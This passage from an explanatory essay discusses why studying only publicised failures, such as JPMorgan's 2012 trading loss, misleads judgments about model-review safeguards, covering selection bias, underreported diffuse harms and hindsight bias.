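These failures became public because of a multibillion-dollar loss, leaked documents, lawsuits, a government investigation and an academic who knew the literature. Successful reviews rarely become public. If JPMorgan's Model Review Group had rejected the new model in January 2012, the bank might have avoided part of its loss, and few people outside it would have heard of the group. ASIC gives a rare published example of a check that worked, in which a lender noticed unexpected credit scores during its weekly monitoring.

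Studying only failures can make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies have someone review their model's output, and 2% of them suffer a serious failure, compared with 4% of the 100 companies without a reviewer. Reviewers halve the risk in this example. But 18 of the 22 failures happen at companies with reviewers, so someone who studied only the failures would find a reviewer in 82% of cases and might conclude that reviewers don't help.

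Some failures are also more likely to come to light than others. A customer who is searched in a shop knows that something has happened, and a reader can look up a missing book. A customer who pays 3% too much for insurance because of a pricing model, or a job applicant who never hears back, has little reason to complain. Inquiries probably reveal least about harms that are small, spread over many people or hard to distinguish from bad luck.

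Hindsight makes the warnings before a failure look clearer than they were. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told a second group that the city had decided against the precaution and that a flood had followed. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but a majority of the second group judged the city's decision negligent.

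Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in the first four months of 2012. Each breach looks like a warning to anyone who knows about the loss, so judging how serious they seemed at the time would require knowing how often other trading offices broke their limits without losing much money. If breaches were common everywhere, a busy risk manager could reasonably have paid little attention to one more, and the bank's mistake was to set limits it did not intend to enforce.

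The same problem affects any list of lessons drawn from a single case. JPMorgan's model ran on manual spreadsheets, but many models that never caused a loss may have done so too. If the bank had approved 50 models that year and 40 of them relied on manual spreadsheets, reviewers could not have picked out the dangerous one from that feature alone.

A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a separate review group will catch a basic formula error. To learn how much a safeguard reduces risk, a company would need to compare failed models with similar ones that went through the same review and did no harm. It would also need to record near misses, including what each reviewer knew and recommended before anyone learned the outcome.
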